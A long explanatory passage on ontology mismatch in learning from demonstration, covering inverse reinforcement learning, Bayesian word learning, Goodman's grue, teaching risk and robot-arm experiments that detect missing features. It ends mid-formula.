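# Ontology mismatch between humans and AI systems in learning from demonstration

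## How concepts shape what a demonstration teaches

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods for teaching machines by example. A person drives a car, guides a robot's arm through a chore, or writes a prompt and the answer it should get, and a program learns from these examples how to act in new situations. The approach suits tasks that people find easier to perform than to describe, including most housework.

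What a program can learn from an example depends on how it represents the world. Computer scientists call the set of things, properties and distinctions that a system tracks its ontology. *An Analysis of Ontology Mismatches* (Visser, Jones and colleagues, 1997) describes two systems with data on houses, one in terms of bricks and windows, the other in terms of rooms and showers to let. Both can be right about the same house and still have trouble exchanging facts about it. In teaching, an ontology mismatch is a difference between the concepts behind a demonstration and the concepts the learner uses to interpret it, and a learner with this mismatch can fit every example but still learn the wrong lesson.

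### One motion, several lessons

Suppose the owner of a robot arm teaches it to bring coffee by gripping the arm and guiding the mug from the machine to her desk. The mug travels slowly, a hand's breadth above the table, and swings wide of an open laptop. She meant "avoid the laptop", but the motion fits "stay low" and "move slowly" just as well. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scene to explain why a single demonstration settles so little. From one path, a robot could infer that it should stay close to the person, avoid the laptop, do both, or simply move in curves. A wrong inference causes no trouble while the table stays as it is, but once someone moves the laptop, the explanations call for different paths.

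Robots learn from such motions in two main ways. The first is imitation learning, in which the robot copies the demonstrator's actions to learn a policy, a rule that maps what it senses to what it does next. This requires no theory of the demonstrator, but it reproduces her mistakes along with her skill. It also works less well away from the examples. Bobu and Peng (2022) point out in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* that the robot's errors compound once it drifts off the demonstrated path.

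Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) goes a step further back and infers a reward function, a rule that scores situations by how good they are for the demonstrator. The robot then plans its own way to a high score. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a robotics paper from MIT and New York University, uses the common linear version, in which the reward of a path τ is

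R(τ) = θ · Φ(τ).

Here Φ(τ) lists the path's features, which are measurable properties, such as the distance from cup to laptop, summed along the path. The vector θ holds one weight per feature, representing how much the person cares about it. The method models the person as "noisily rational": she produces a path with probability proportional to exp(θ · Φ(τ)), so good paths are much more likely than bad ones, but she can still make mistakes. The method learns by finding the weights that make her actual paths probable.

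Suppose the laptop stands in the far corner of the table, and the robot tracks distance from the laptop (φ₁) and distance from that corner (φ₂). The two distances are equal on every path, so the reward, with weights θ₁ and θ₂, is (θ₁ + θ₂)φ₁. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) therefore give every path the same probability. A thousand more demonstrations with this setup would determine the sum of the weights but not how it is split between them. The split matters once the laptop moves, because the two distances then differ.

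Even a short list of features can express many preferences. Hwang and colleagues gave their simulated robot arm five features: distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. They counted 242 different preferences, with each feature wanted, unwanted or irrelevant. None of them would describe the preference of someone who cared about the noise of the motors. IRL would still return weights for that person, and would attribute the quiet, careful motion to whichever of the five features happened to correlate with it.

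### Examples and the space of hypotheses

Children face this problem whenever they learn a word. An adult points at Max, a Dalmatian, and says "dog". The word might mean dogs, Dalmatians, animals, spotted things, only Max, or the front half of a dog. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) presents a mathematical model of how people narrow down the meaning from a handful of examples, and tests it on adults and preschoolers.

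The model starts from a hypothesis space, which contains all the meanings the learner can consider. Each hypothesis h picks out a set of objects. Bayes' rule scores h by multiplying its prior (how plausible the meaning was before any examples) by its likelihood (how probable the examples would be if h were correct). Xu and Tenenbaum assume that the examples are drawn at random from the true concept. If the concept covers N objects, each example has probability 1/N, and n examples together have probability (1/N)ⁿ. A hypothesis that fails to cover one of the examples has a likelihood of zero. Among the hypotheses that fit, smaller ones have higher likelihoods, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples, which Xu and Tenenbaum call the size principle.

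If there are 10 dalmatians and 100 dogs, one dalmatian labelled "fep" favours "dalmatian" over "dog" as the meaning by 10 to 1. Three dalmatians favour it by 1,000 to 1, because the probability of those three examples is (1/10)³ under "dalmatian" and (1/100)³ under "dog". "Dog" remains possible, but it would make the run of dalmatians a suspicious coincidence. A strong prior for "dog" can outweigh the early evidence. A learner who starts out thinking "dog" 20 times as plausible will still favour it by 2 to 1 after one example, but will favour "dalmatian" by 50 to 1 after three. Its probability of calling a Labrador a fep drops from two in three to about one in fifty.

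People generalize a new word more narrowly after several similar examples than after one. Xu and Tenenbaum showed 22 students photographs of one or three objects with a made-up name, and asked them to pick out the other objects with that name from an array of 24. After a single example, the students extended the word to 76% of the objects that matched at the everyday level (other dogs for a dalmatian, other peppers for a green pepper). After three near-identical examples, such as three dalmatians, they extended it to 16%. Every category that fit the first example also fit the second and third, so elimination cannot explain the change.

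In a later experiment with three- and four-year-olds, some children heard one toy named three times, and others heard three similar toys named once each. The first group extended the word to 40% of everyday-level matches, and the second to 6%. The children evidently counted objects rather than utterances as examples, so the n in the formula depends on what the learner treats as an object. A program that stored only pairs of picture and word would count three examples in both cases.

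If "dalmatian" is removed from the hypothesis space, leaving only "dog" and "animal", and there are 1,000 animals, the three dalmatians favour "dog" over "animal" by 1,000 to 1. The same evidence that led one learner to narrow the word to dalmatians makes this one more confident that it covers poodles, and more dalmatians would make it more confident still. When the hypothesis space lacks the intended concept, extra data of the same kind can raise confidence without reducing error. I think this feature of ontology mismatch causes the most trouble in practice, including in the robot cases.

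Giving the learner every possible concept does not help. Xu and Tenenbaum show that if all subsets of objects start out equally plausible, the best hypothesis under the size principle is always the set that contains only the observed examples, so the learner never generalises. To learn anything from three dalmatians, it has to rule out most groupings before it sees the first dalmatian.

*Word learning as category formation* disputes the model's assumption that a learner scores a large set of ready-made hypotheses against everything it has seen. The assumption that examples are random is also fragile, and for robots it is usually false. The coffee drinker has only one desk and one laptop, so a learner that applied the size principle strictly would conclude that she cares about that particular laptop on that particular desk. Despite both objections, learning still depends on concepts, because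 even a learner that forms its categories as it goes needs properties by which to group things.

### Why the data do not choose the concepts

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic reason to doubt that enough evidence would eventually single out the right concepts. In his example, a thing is "grue" if it is examined before a certain future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, this evidence supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green", yet the two hypotheses give conflicting predictions for an emerald first examined after t.

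The definition of "grue" mentions a time only because it starts from "green" and "blue". Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t and otherwise green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen", and could object to the mention of a time just as we might object to it in the definition of "grue". The logic and grammar of the two languages give no reason to prefer either one.

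Goodman's answer was that people project "green" into the future because it is entrenched, meaning that they have a long record of successful projections with it and none with "grue". Goodman (1984) wrote that "use of wrong categories will make an induction invalid". This causes little trouble for a human pupil, who shares a species and usually a language with the teacher, and therefore most of the teacher's entrenched categories. A robot gets its categories from a designer's list or from training data. "Far from the laptop" and "far from the corner" both fit its demonstrations, just as "green" and "grue" both fit the emeralds seen so far, and the robot has no history with people that would favour one over the other.

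### Comparing two representations

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng et al., 2024) defines this problem formally. A person and a robot share a world in state s, but neither sees all of it. The person receives observations o_H through eyes and ears, and the robot receives o_R through cameras and joint sensors. Each applies a representation, a function that turns raw observations into the features it acts on. The human's representation is φ_H and the robot's is φ_R. The person acts on φ_H(o_H), but the robot interprets her actions as if they were based on φ_R(o_R). Imitation learning and reward learning both make this substitution, usually implicitly.

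Their measure of alignment asks how well a simple map recovers the human's features from the robot's:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = − min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R).

F is a matrix, so it can only rescale and add up the robot's features. The sum measures the error of the best such F over all sequences of states. The last term subtracts a penalty λ for every dimension of the robot's representation, to discourage features unrelated to the task. A higher ψ means better alignment.

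Suppose the owner thinks in terms of laptop distance and mug tilt. A robot that tracks twice the laptop distance, the tilt, and the distance to a fruit bowl does well because F can halve the first number, keep the second and drop the third. The error is zero and the penalty is 3λ. A robot that tracks only tilt has a smaller penalty, but no matrix can recover laptop distance from tilt. A robot that works from raw camera images has all the information in its pixels, but F must be a simple map, and a simple map can't extract the laptop distance from them. A complicated enough function could, but fitting one would take far more labelled examples than a person wants to supply.

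The measure is useful, but nobody can write down φ_H, so researchers have to approximate it from labels or from features they chose themselves. The formula also ignores how much the person cares about each feature. For example, the feature "mug is above the keyboard" equals 0 in almost every state and 1 in a few, so leaving it out adds very little squared error. With a large enough λ, a robot that lacks this feature gets a better score than one that has it, even though it may be the one thing the robot's owner cares about.

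### Kinds of mismatch

The simplest mismatch is a missing feature. If the robot does not represent laptops, no number of demonstrated detours will teach it to avoid them. The opposite fault is an irrelevant feature. If the robot tracks its distance from a bowl and the demonstrated path happens to stay close to the bowl, the robot learns to keep the mug near the bowl, even when the bowl has moved. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* lists both faults and a third, features at the wrong level of generality. For example, the owner wants all her electronics kept dry, but the robot has learned only about laptops and carries the mug over her phone.

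Translating specific concepts into more general ones is easier than the reverse. Visser and colleagues compared two independently built ontologies of student records. Cardiff's had a single term for passing a year, while Liverpool's separated students who passed from students whom the university deemed to have passed, for instance after an illness. Merging Liverpool's two terms into Cardiff's one is easy, though it loses some detail. Splitting Cardiff's term into Liverpool's two requires information that the Cardiff record does not contain. Categories that cut across each other are even harder to translate, as when one system sorts animals into mammals and birds and another into carnivores and herbivores. The most specific class the two systems share may then be as broad as "animal", which is too coarse to be of much use.

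A demonstrator can also have fewer concepts than the learner. Suppose the arm's force sensors detect that one stretch of the table wobbles, but its owner has never noticed. If her path crosses that stretch, IRL counts this as evidence that she does not mind the wobble, when in fact she has no view about it. People often plan with a simplified picture of a task, which psychologists call a construal, and a learner with a fuller picture can mistake an oversight for a preference. The alignment measure barely reflects this problem, because everything in her representation can be recovered from the robot's and only the size penalty accounts for the robot's extra concepts.

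Finally, two agents can share the same concepts but differ in which one they assume by default. After seeing one example of a new word, Xu and Tenenbaum's preschoolers extended it to 31% or 40% of everyday-level matches, depending on the experiment, while adults extended it to 76%. Multiplying the model's prior for "dog", "truck" and "pepper" by ten raised its correlation with adults' answers from 0.89 to 0.99, but lowered its correlation with children's answers from 0.91 to 0.89. It looks as if the children and adults had the same categories but different defaults. However, after three varied examples, such as three different animals, the children also extended the word to fewer members of the broad category than adults did (62% against 87%), and Xu and Tenenbaum allow that the children's categories may have differed as well.

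If a robot represents both "laptop" and "electronics" and guesses "laptop" first, a second demonstration with a detour round a phone is enough to correct it. A robot with no concept of electronics would only add phones to the list of things it avoids, and would still soak the tablet.

### Errors with other causes

Demonstrations often mislead for reasons unrelated to concepts. If a person's hand wavers near the laptop, for example, the robot is shown a path she did not intend. Noise of this kind tends to average out over many demonstrations, while a concept mismatch persists. The two are hard to tell apart from a few examples, because under the noisily rational model any path that the robot's features fail to explain can be treated as a slip. Bobu and Peng describe a worse variant, feature confusion, in which the person responds to something outside the robot's representation but the robot's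 features explain her behaviour anyway, so the robot has no sign of the error. They suggest that only more, and more varied, human input will expose it, once no single hypothesis can explain all of that input.

Divided attention can also look like an ontology mismatch. In the opening example of *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a person concentrates on keeping a cup upright and avoiding collisions, so she passes a laptop at varying distances even though the distance matters to her. She and the robot both have the concept of distance from the laptop, but her demonstrations don't convey that it matters. The paper's method models how much a feature varies when people attend to it and when they don't, identifies the features whose importance the demonstrations probably left unclear, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them. Real users gave more informative corrections when the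 robot explained which feature was in doubt. The method works only for features the robot already has.

People can have different priorities without an ontology mismatch. Bobu and Peng contrast a person who wants coffee as fast as possible, even if it spills, with one who would rather wait than risk a spill. Both think in terms of speed and spillage. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), they share the features Φ but differ in the weights θ, which IRL was designed to infer.

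The formalism of Bobu and colleagues gives the person and the robot separate sets of actions and separate sensors. A robot whose wrist cannot turn as far as a human's will have to keep a mug level in some other way, but it can still have a good concept of "level". Differences in sensors are harder to separate from differences in concepts. A robot that cannot sense heat cannot tell a full mug of hot coffee from one that went cold an hour ago. If its owner handles the two differently, the robot will have to explain her behavior by some other difference between them.

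## A learner that cannot see the features that matter

The harm a missing feature does depends on how much the demonstrator cares about it. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) quantify this harm in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*. Their demonstrator is a teacher who knows the true reward function and can give the learner new features as well as demonstrations.

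### Five cells in a row

Their smallest example is a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, from left to right. An agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. The best policy is to move right and then alternate between the two rightmost cells.

The learner can tell only whether it is in the central cell. Like many IRL methods, it matches feature expectations. For each of its features, it adds up the discounted visits a policy is expected to make, and it looks for a policy with the same totals as the teacher's. An optimal teacher who starts in the centre visits it only once, at the start, which counts as 1. If she starts one cell to the left, she gets there after one step, which counts as γ, and if she starts at the far left, she gets there after two,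 which counts as γ². If she starts in either of the two cells on the right, she never goes there. The average over the five starting cells is (1 + γ + γ²)/5, or 0.542 when γ is 0.9.

The mirror-image policy moves left, then goes back and forth between the two worst cells. It crosses the centre from the right-hand cells instead of the left-hand ones, so its total is also 0.542. The learner has no reason to prefer either policy, and more demonstrations would only confirm the total of 0.542. If the five reward weights are scaled to a vector of length 1, the optimal policy has an expected score of 3.92 and its mirror image has −3.92.

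Haug and colleagues point out that a worse demonstration would be safer. If the teacher heads for the centre and then moves back and forth between it and the cell to its right, the teacher scores only 1.32. A deterministic policy always makes the same move in the same cell. The only such policy that the learner could confuse with the teacher's is its mirror image, which scores −1.32, so the worst outcome is much less bad.

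The safer demonstration also lowers the best score the learner can get, because every policy in this world has a mirror image with the opposite score. A learner that picks between the two at random with equal probability will average zero whatever the teacher shows it, so the safer demonstration only makes sense for a teacher who cares about the worst case. Such a teacher should instead demonstrate an even safer, though odder, policy of moving to whichever end is nearer and going right from the centre. This policy spends a lot of time in the worst two cells, but the learner can't do worse than −0.84.

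A cautious demonstration can also raise the average if the learner can see the safe alternative. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024), Messikommer, Xing and colleagues built a maze with a path running through lava. The teacher program could tell the path from the lava, but the student program classed both as "occupied". When the teacher trained only for its own reward, it took the path, and students that imitated it failed. The researchers then penalised the teacher for entering places where the student would predict different actions from the teacher's. The teacher learned to go around the maze, and the student reached the goal in every test run.

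The same method helped a simulated robot arm, guided by a camera, open a drawer. It succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 61% when the alignment between teacher and student was switched off. For a drone avoiding pillars, the gain was smaller, from 38% to 46% over three training runs. Ordinary imitation succeeded at most 8% of the time, even though all the teachers succeeded more than 98% of the time.

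### The teaching risk

Haug and colleagues use a matrix A, which they call the learner's worldview, to describe what the learner sees. If φ(s) is the vector of true features in state s, the learner sees Aφ(s). In the five-cell world, φ(s) has a 1 for the current cell and four 0s, and A is (0 0 1 0 0), which picks out the third entry. Other matrices could keep several features or blend them. Two policies look identical to the learner if A maps the difference between their feature expectations to zero. The vectors that A maps to zero form its kernel, written ker A.

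The teaching risk measures how much reward can hide there:

ρ(A; w*) = max ⟨w*, v⟩, over all v in ker A with ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

Here w* is the vector of true reward weights, scaled to length 1, and ⟨w*, v⟩ is the change in reward when the features change by v. The risk is therefore the largest gain or loss in reward that an invisible change of size 1 can cause. It equals the length of the projection of w* onto the kernel and lies between 0 and 1.

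For the five cells, the projection deletes the weights of the cells the learner can see. The squares of the original weights sum to 2.5, which gives the following risks.

| Features the learner has | Weights it cannot see (before scaling) | Teaching risk |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1) | √(2.5/2.5) = 1 |
| Centre and right end | (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | √(1.5/2.5) ≈ 0.77 |
| Centre and both ends | (0, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | √(0.5/2.5) ≈ 0.45 |
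| Centre and a feature equal to the reward | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |

A learner that could see every cell except the centre would also have a teaching risk of 0, because the teacher's reward for the central cell is 0. The alignment measure of Bobu and colleagues would still give this learner a worse score for the missing feature.

A teacher who adds the feature in the last row of the table has told the learner the reward function and doesn't need to demonstrate anything. Haug and colleagues therefore let the teacher choose only from a fixed list of teachable features.

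### What a low risk guarantees

Their first theorem limits how much worse than the teacher the learner can do. Let μ(π) be the vector of true feature expectations of a policy π, with π_T the teacher's policy and π_L the learner's. If ‖A(μ(π_T) − μ(π_L))‖ < ε, then

|⟨w*, μ(π_T) − μ(π_L)⟩| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) · diam μ(Π).

The left-hand side is the gap between their true scores. On the right, ε is how closely the learner matches the teacher in the features it has. σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A rescales a difference orthogonal to its kernel. If A greatly shrinks differences in some feature, the learner can be far off on that feature and still appear to match, so a small σ(A) loosens the bound. diam μ(Π) is the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, or roughly how differently policies can behave in this world.

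The proof separates the difference between the two policies into a part the learner can see and a part it can't. The visible part is shorter than ε/σ(A), and since w* has length 1, it can't change the score by more than that. The invisible part has length at most diam μ(Π), and each unit of it changes the score by at most ρ.

The guarantee is appropriately weak for the original five-cell learner. The feature expectations of the optimal policy and its mirror image are 8.30 apart, so with a risk of 1, their scores could differ by up to 8.30. The actual difference is 7.85.

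Once the learner can also see the right end, the bound is much too loose. At a risk of 0.77 it still allows a gap of more than 6, but the real gap is zero. The optimal policy visits the right end more often than any other policy, so a learner that matches its visits there has to copy the teacher exactly. The bound is loose because the theorem covers every direction in the kernel, including those in which no two policies differ. In experiments by Haug and colleagues, learners also often did well at fairly high risk.

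According to Proposition 1, if ρ(A; w*) > 0, a truly optimal policy π* is suboptimal for every reward function ⟨w, Aφ(s)⟩ that the learner could build from its own features. The learner then could not make sense of the teacher's behaviour, which would be a problem for IRL because it depends on finding a reward function for which that behaviour is optimal.

The proof assumes, however, that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary. In a world with finitely many states and actions, this set has flat faces and corners, and the conclusion can fail. It fails for the five-cell learner that sees the centre and the right end. That learner's risk is 0.77, yet a reward of 1 for the right end and 0 for the centre makes the teacher's policy optimal.

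A second theorem, which does not depend on smoothness, guarantees that there is a reward function in the learner's features under which the truly optimal policy is nearly optimal. Under that reward function, the policy falls short of the optimum by at most diam μ(Π) · ‖A‖ · ρ/√(1 − ρ²), where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. This bound goes to zero as the risk does.

### Teaching features instead of behaviour

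If demonstrations aren't enough to teach the task, the teacher can add a feature. This could mean installing a sensor on a robot, describing the feature to it in words, or pointing out something a human learner has overlooked. Haug and colleagues' algorithm, TRGREEDY, works in rounds. In each round, the teacher adds whichever teachable feature lowers the risk most, and the learner trains again on the demonstrations. In the five-cell world, if the teachable features are single cells, TRGREEDY first adds one of the ends, since an inner cell would only lower the risk to 0.95. It then adds the other end, which lowers the risk again but doesn't improve the learner's behaviour, because the learner can already copy the teacher perfectly.

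The experiments used larger grids with random rewards. One grid had 20 by 20 cells, divided into blocks of four, with one feature per block and 100 in all. Haug and colleagues gave learners random worldviews with 1 to 100 dimensions and found that performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. Learners also performed better at high teaching risk when the discount factor was close to 1, because with little discounting a learner can do well by knowing one good place, even a distant one.

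They then compared ways of choosing features in 100 random worlds, each with 70 teachable features. TRGREEDY did clearly better than random choice. A rival method that simulated the learner's training with every candidate feature did slightly better than TRGREEDY, but it was far slower and required the teacher to know the learner's algorithm. With TRGREEDY, the teacher only needs to know the true reward and what the learner can't see. In a smaller world with a few large rewards and obstacles, TRGREEDY usually began with a high-reward block or an obstacle, as a sensible human teacher would.

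The simulations built in the method's assumptions, so these results support it only where those assumptions hold. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. If spilling coffee matters only when the mug is both full and above the laptop, that combination has to be a feature of its own. The method also assumes that the learner's features are weighted sums of the teacher's, which rules out a robot that works from camera pixels and any learner that tracks something the teacher has never thought of.

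A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, which published the paper, asked how anyone could calculate the risk in practice, since people usually turn to IRL because they don't know w*. Formally, the teacher calculates it, and she is assumed to know w*. But a person who can write down all her reward weights and list the features her robot lacks has already done most of the work that demonstrations were supposed to save her. The method looks more useful to an engineer who understands the task well and is deciding which sensor to buy. Later work has mostly left the problem alone. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) surveys research on teaching IRL learners and cites only the paper by Haug and colleagues for feature mismatch.

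### When the teacher does not know what the learner sees

A teacher who doesn't know the learner's worldview could set it an exam. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studies a teacher program whose features differ from the learner's. If the learner answers with numerical predictions, the teacher can work out the learner's current state in terms of the teacher's own features, and needs only as many independent questions as it has features. However, the paper assumes a one-to-one map between the two sets of features, so the learner has all the information in a different form and its teaching risk is zero. The exam helps the teacher translate between the two forms, but it would not let the five-cell learner see the cells hidden from it.

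In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) tested a less formal exam, in which the learner shows what it expects the teacher to do next. They asked 87 people to teach an on-screen learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in an outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. In the feedback condition, each time the teacher picked an object, the learner moved towards the bin where it expected the object to go.

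Some of these learners had no feature for shape, so they could never learn the outer-ring rule. Feedback helped their teachers judge much more accurately how badly the learners understood that rule. It also led the teachers to give more examples, particularly from the outer ring, until they realised that the learners could not learn the rule. These learners performed worse with feedback than without it, probably because they used position to explain placements that depended on shape, and so lost some of what they had got right.

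Other learners did have the shape feature but started with a strong bias towards the nearest bin, and feedback improved their final performance. A teacher who sees an outer-ring object heading for the nearest bin may not know which kind of learner she has. More examples will correct the bias, but they won't help a learner without the feature.

Huang and colleagues' simulated teachers could tell which feature was missing, but they started with a short list of possible learners that included the right one. Human teachers have no such list. They may also misread the feedback. When a real robot used its gaze to show what it expected, only 9 of 17 participants understood what the gaze meant. Everyone also taught without feedback first, so any improvement may have come from practice.

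A teacher may not need to know exactly which feature a learner is missing if the learner can manage without it. In *A Computational Model of Teacher-Student Co-Adaptation* (2025), Balzan, Santos and colleagues simulated groups of students who had to identify a target from 15 yes-or-no features. Each student was blind to five of them, but the other ten were always enough to identify the target. One teacher program learned from experience which features each group tended to miss. After 40 targets, it got 91% of students to the right answer, but every student in the group succeeded in only 40 of 300 cases. The teacher had adapted to the majority in each group, and 99% of those students succeeded, compared with 14% of the minority.

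When students could also ask about features, every group succeeded, in an average of 9.1 steps. Every group also succeeded when the teacher announced all the features in a fixed order, but this took an average of 13.7 steps. So a teacher who didn't know which features the students couldn't see could compensate by saying more than seemed necessary. Saying more wouldn't help in the five-cell world, because nothing the learner can see indicates which side is better.

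Teaching can also suffer when both sides have all the information but organise it differently. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, had machine teachers show labelled examples to 480 people. The teacher's and student's grids contained the same items, but some were in different places. The teacher picked one example near the middle of each category on its own grid, and the student used these examples to label everything else. On the student's grid, the same example could be surrounded by members of other categories.

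People generally learned more from teachers whose grids resembled their own. They were about as accurate with an error-free teacher whose alignment was 0.3 as with a teacher whose alignment was 0.8 and error rate was 40%. This comparison is limited because Sucholutsky and colleagues used only accurate teachers and simulated the errors afterwards by changing the answer key. They did not observe how people respond to wrong labels. The effect of alignment was less clear when each category filled a column of the grid instead of a quadrant. With blank cells in columns, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was 0.59 and not statistically significant. Many participants apparently didn't expect categories to be columns and grouped the cells in other ways.

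A teacher who knows the student's grid can choose examples to suit it. In Sucholutsky and colleagues' simulations, this worked best with one student, and the benefit fell quickly as the class grew, because examples that suited one student's grid confused students with different grids.

In some recent systems, the learner tells the teacher what it has understood. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) describes a learner that estimates its teacher's false beliefs about it and corrects them. The 30 people who taught it a card-sorting rule chose more informative cards, although they felt no more confident that it was learning. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) applies the idea to reward learning with several teachers, who lose track of what the others have taught. In a study with 101 people, the learner's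 corrections brought its final estimate closer to the true reward. In both systems, though, the learner and the teacher use the same features. A learner with no concept of colour could not report that it is unsure whether the rule depends on colour.

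## A robot arm with no concept of the user's body

A learner may be able to detect that none of its concepts explains what a person is doing, even if it cannot name the missing concept. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built this check into a robot arm with seven joints. Twelve people guided the arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a high cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to a point just above a table. The robot had three features for explaining their movements: the efficiency of the motion, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from the laptop. In some trials the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies to avoid spilling coffee on their clothes, but the robot had no feature for the cup's distance from a person.

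Roboticists call this hypothesis-space misspecification, meaning that what the person wants is far from every reward function the robot can consider. The usual ways of tracking uncertainty don't reveal the problem. Like the word learner with no concept of dalmatians, the robot settles on the least bad hypothesis it has.

### Confidence as a second unknown

The robot works with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. A path x costs θ · Φ(x), with Φ now holding the robot's three features. The demonstrator is noisily rational, as in other IRL methods, but the formula has an extra number, β:

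P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β θ · Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β θ · Φ(x̄)).

The sum is over alternative paths x̄, and the researchers used 1,500 from a motion planner. At β = 0 every path is equally probable, as if the person moved at random. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best path under θ. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it together with θ, starting with equal belief in every combination of 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. All the weight vectors have length 1, because otherwise the robot could double θ and halve β without changing any prediction, which would make the size of β meaningless.

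Suppose there are four possible paths, and "avoid the laptop" gives them costs of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The path with cost 0 has a probability of 25% if β is 0 and 95% if β is 3, so taking it is evidence for the higher value. The path with cost 2 has probabilities of 25% and 0.2%, so taking it is evidence for β = 0 by about 100 to 1. If the person's path looks just as poor under "stay near the table" and every other weighting θ, then a low β fits best under every θ, which is the sign of a missing concept. At β = 0, all the hypotheses make the same prediction, so the demonstration does not change the robot's beliefs about θ.

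Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot that can't explain a correction could stop and ask what the person meant if the two are sharing a task, or ignore the correction if it gets only occasional ones.

### Twelve people and a cup of coffee

The researchers began with a few test cases. A computer-generated path that stayed as close as possible to the table led to the right weights and the highest β. When a real person attempted the same task, the weights were still right but β was lower. A computer-generated path that kept perfectly clear of the person's body left the probability spread over all the weights and concentrated at the lowest values of β. β was therefore lower for a perfect demonstration of a preference the robot had no concept of than for an imperfect demonstration of one it could represent. This ordering is necessary for β to distinguish mismatch from noise.

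When the 12 participants in the main trials tried to protect the laptop, 10 of their demonstrations gave high confidence in the hypothesis that only the laptop mattered. The other two passed too close to the laptop. Pooling all 12 demonstrations increased confidence in the weights, but the most probable β was about 1, compared with about 100 for a single clean demonstration.

When the participants tried to protect their bodies, none of the 19 weightings explained what they did. The robot's belief stayed roughly even across the weightings, at low β, and pooling the 12 demonstrations shifted it further towards the lowest values of β. The robot did not learn to keep coffee away from people, but it also learned nothing false about the laptop or the table.

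Low confidence can also be a false alarm. When the task was to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, in a smooth, natural motion. The robot's feature added up the distance to the table at every point along the path, so its ideal path dropped straight to the tabletop and then ran along just above it. A single human demonstration did not clearly favor any hypothesis, although all 12 together led to the right one with a reasonably high β. The participants' concept of "close to the table" differed slightly from the designers', and the robot's model treated the difference as poor execution by the participants.

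### When protecting the body looks like avoiding the laptop

In another trial, the participants again protected their bodies but started from a different position. Some of the paths that curved away from the person now also stayed well clear of the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared only about the laptop. The formula uses only a demonstration's features, and this path had the features of a good laptop-avoiding path, so the robot could not distinguish it from an attempt to protect the laptop.

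This is a case of feature confusion, and the robot has no cue to stop or ask. Bobu and colleagues partly defend the result because the robot has at least found weights that produce the right behaviour through another feature. But if someone moves the laptop, the robot may carry the coffee right past the user.

Other participants took the shortest route that avoided their bodies and ignored the laptop. Their demonstrations gave low confidence in every hypothesis. With all 12 demonstrations pooled, confidence remained low but was slightly higher for the laptop hypothesis than for the rest.

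In the four-path example, pooling three demonstrations of the path with cost 0 favours β = 3 over β = 0 by 55 to 1. Adding one demonstration of the path with cost 2 shifts the odds to about 2 to 1 in favour of β = 0. But β = 1 is now favoured over both, by 6 to 1 over β = 0 and about 12 to 1 over β = 3. The robot also inferred an intermediate β from ten careful laptop-avoiders and two careless ones. It is therefore hard to tell from β alone whether people are trying to avoid the laptop and sometimes slip, or are trying to do something else that often coincides with avoiding it.

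The coffee trials demonstrate the problem but don't measure how common it is. They took place in one setting with three features, and the researchers compared plots of the robot's beliefs instead of choosing an alarm threshold and counting errors.

### Learning from a push

People also teach robots by correcting them in the middle of a task. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe a woman who pushes an arm away because it has come too close to her. The push also brings the arm a little nearer to the table. If the robot tracks the table but not her body, it learns to move lower. The standard update has this result built in:

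θ_new = θ − α(Φ(x_D) − Φ(x_R)).

Here x_R is the planned path, x_D is the path after the push, and α is the learning rate. Every feature that the push changes gets a new weight, whether or not the person meant to change that feature.

Inferring β and θ jointly takes too long while the arm is moving, so the researchers found a shortcut based on effort. If someone wanted the arm lower, she would push it down, and a mostly sideways push would be a strange way to go about it. The robot therefore calculates the smallest push, u*, that would have changed its features by the same amount as the actual push, u_H, and estimates

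β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

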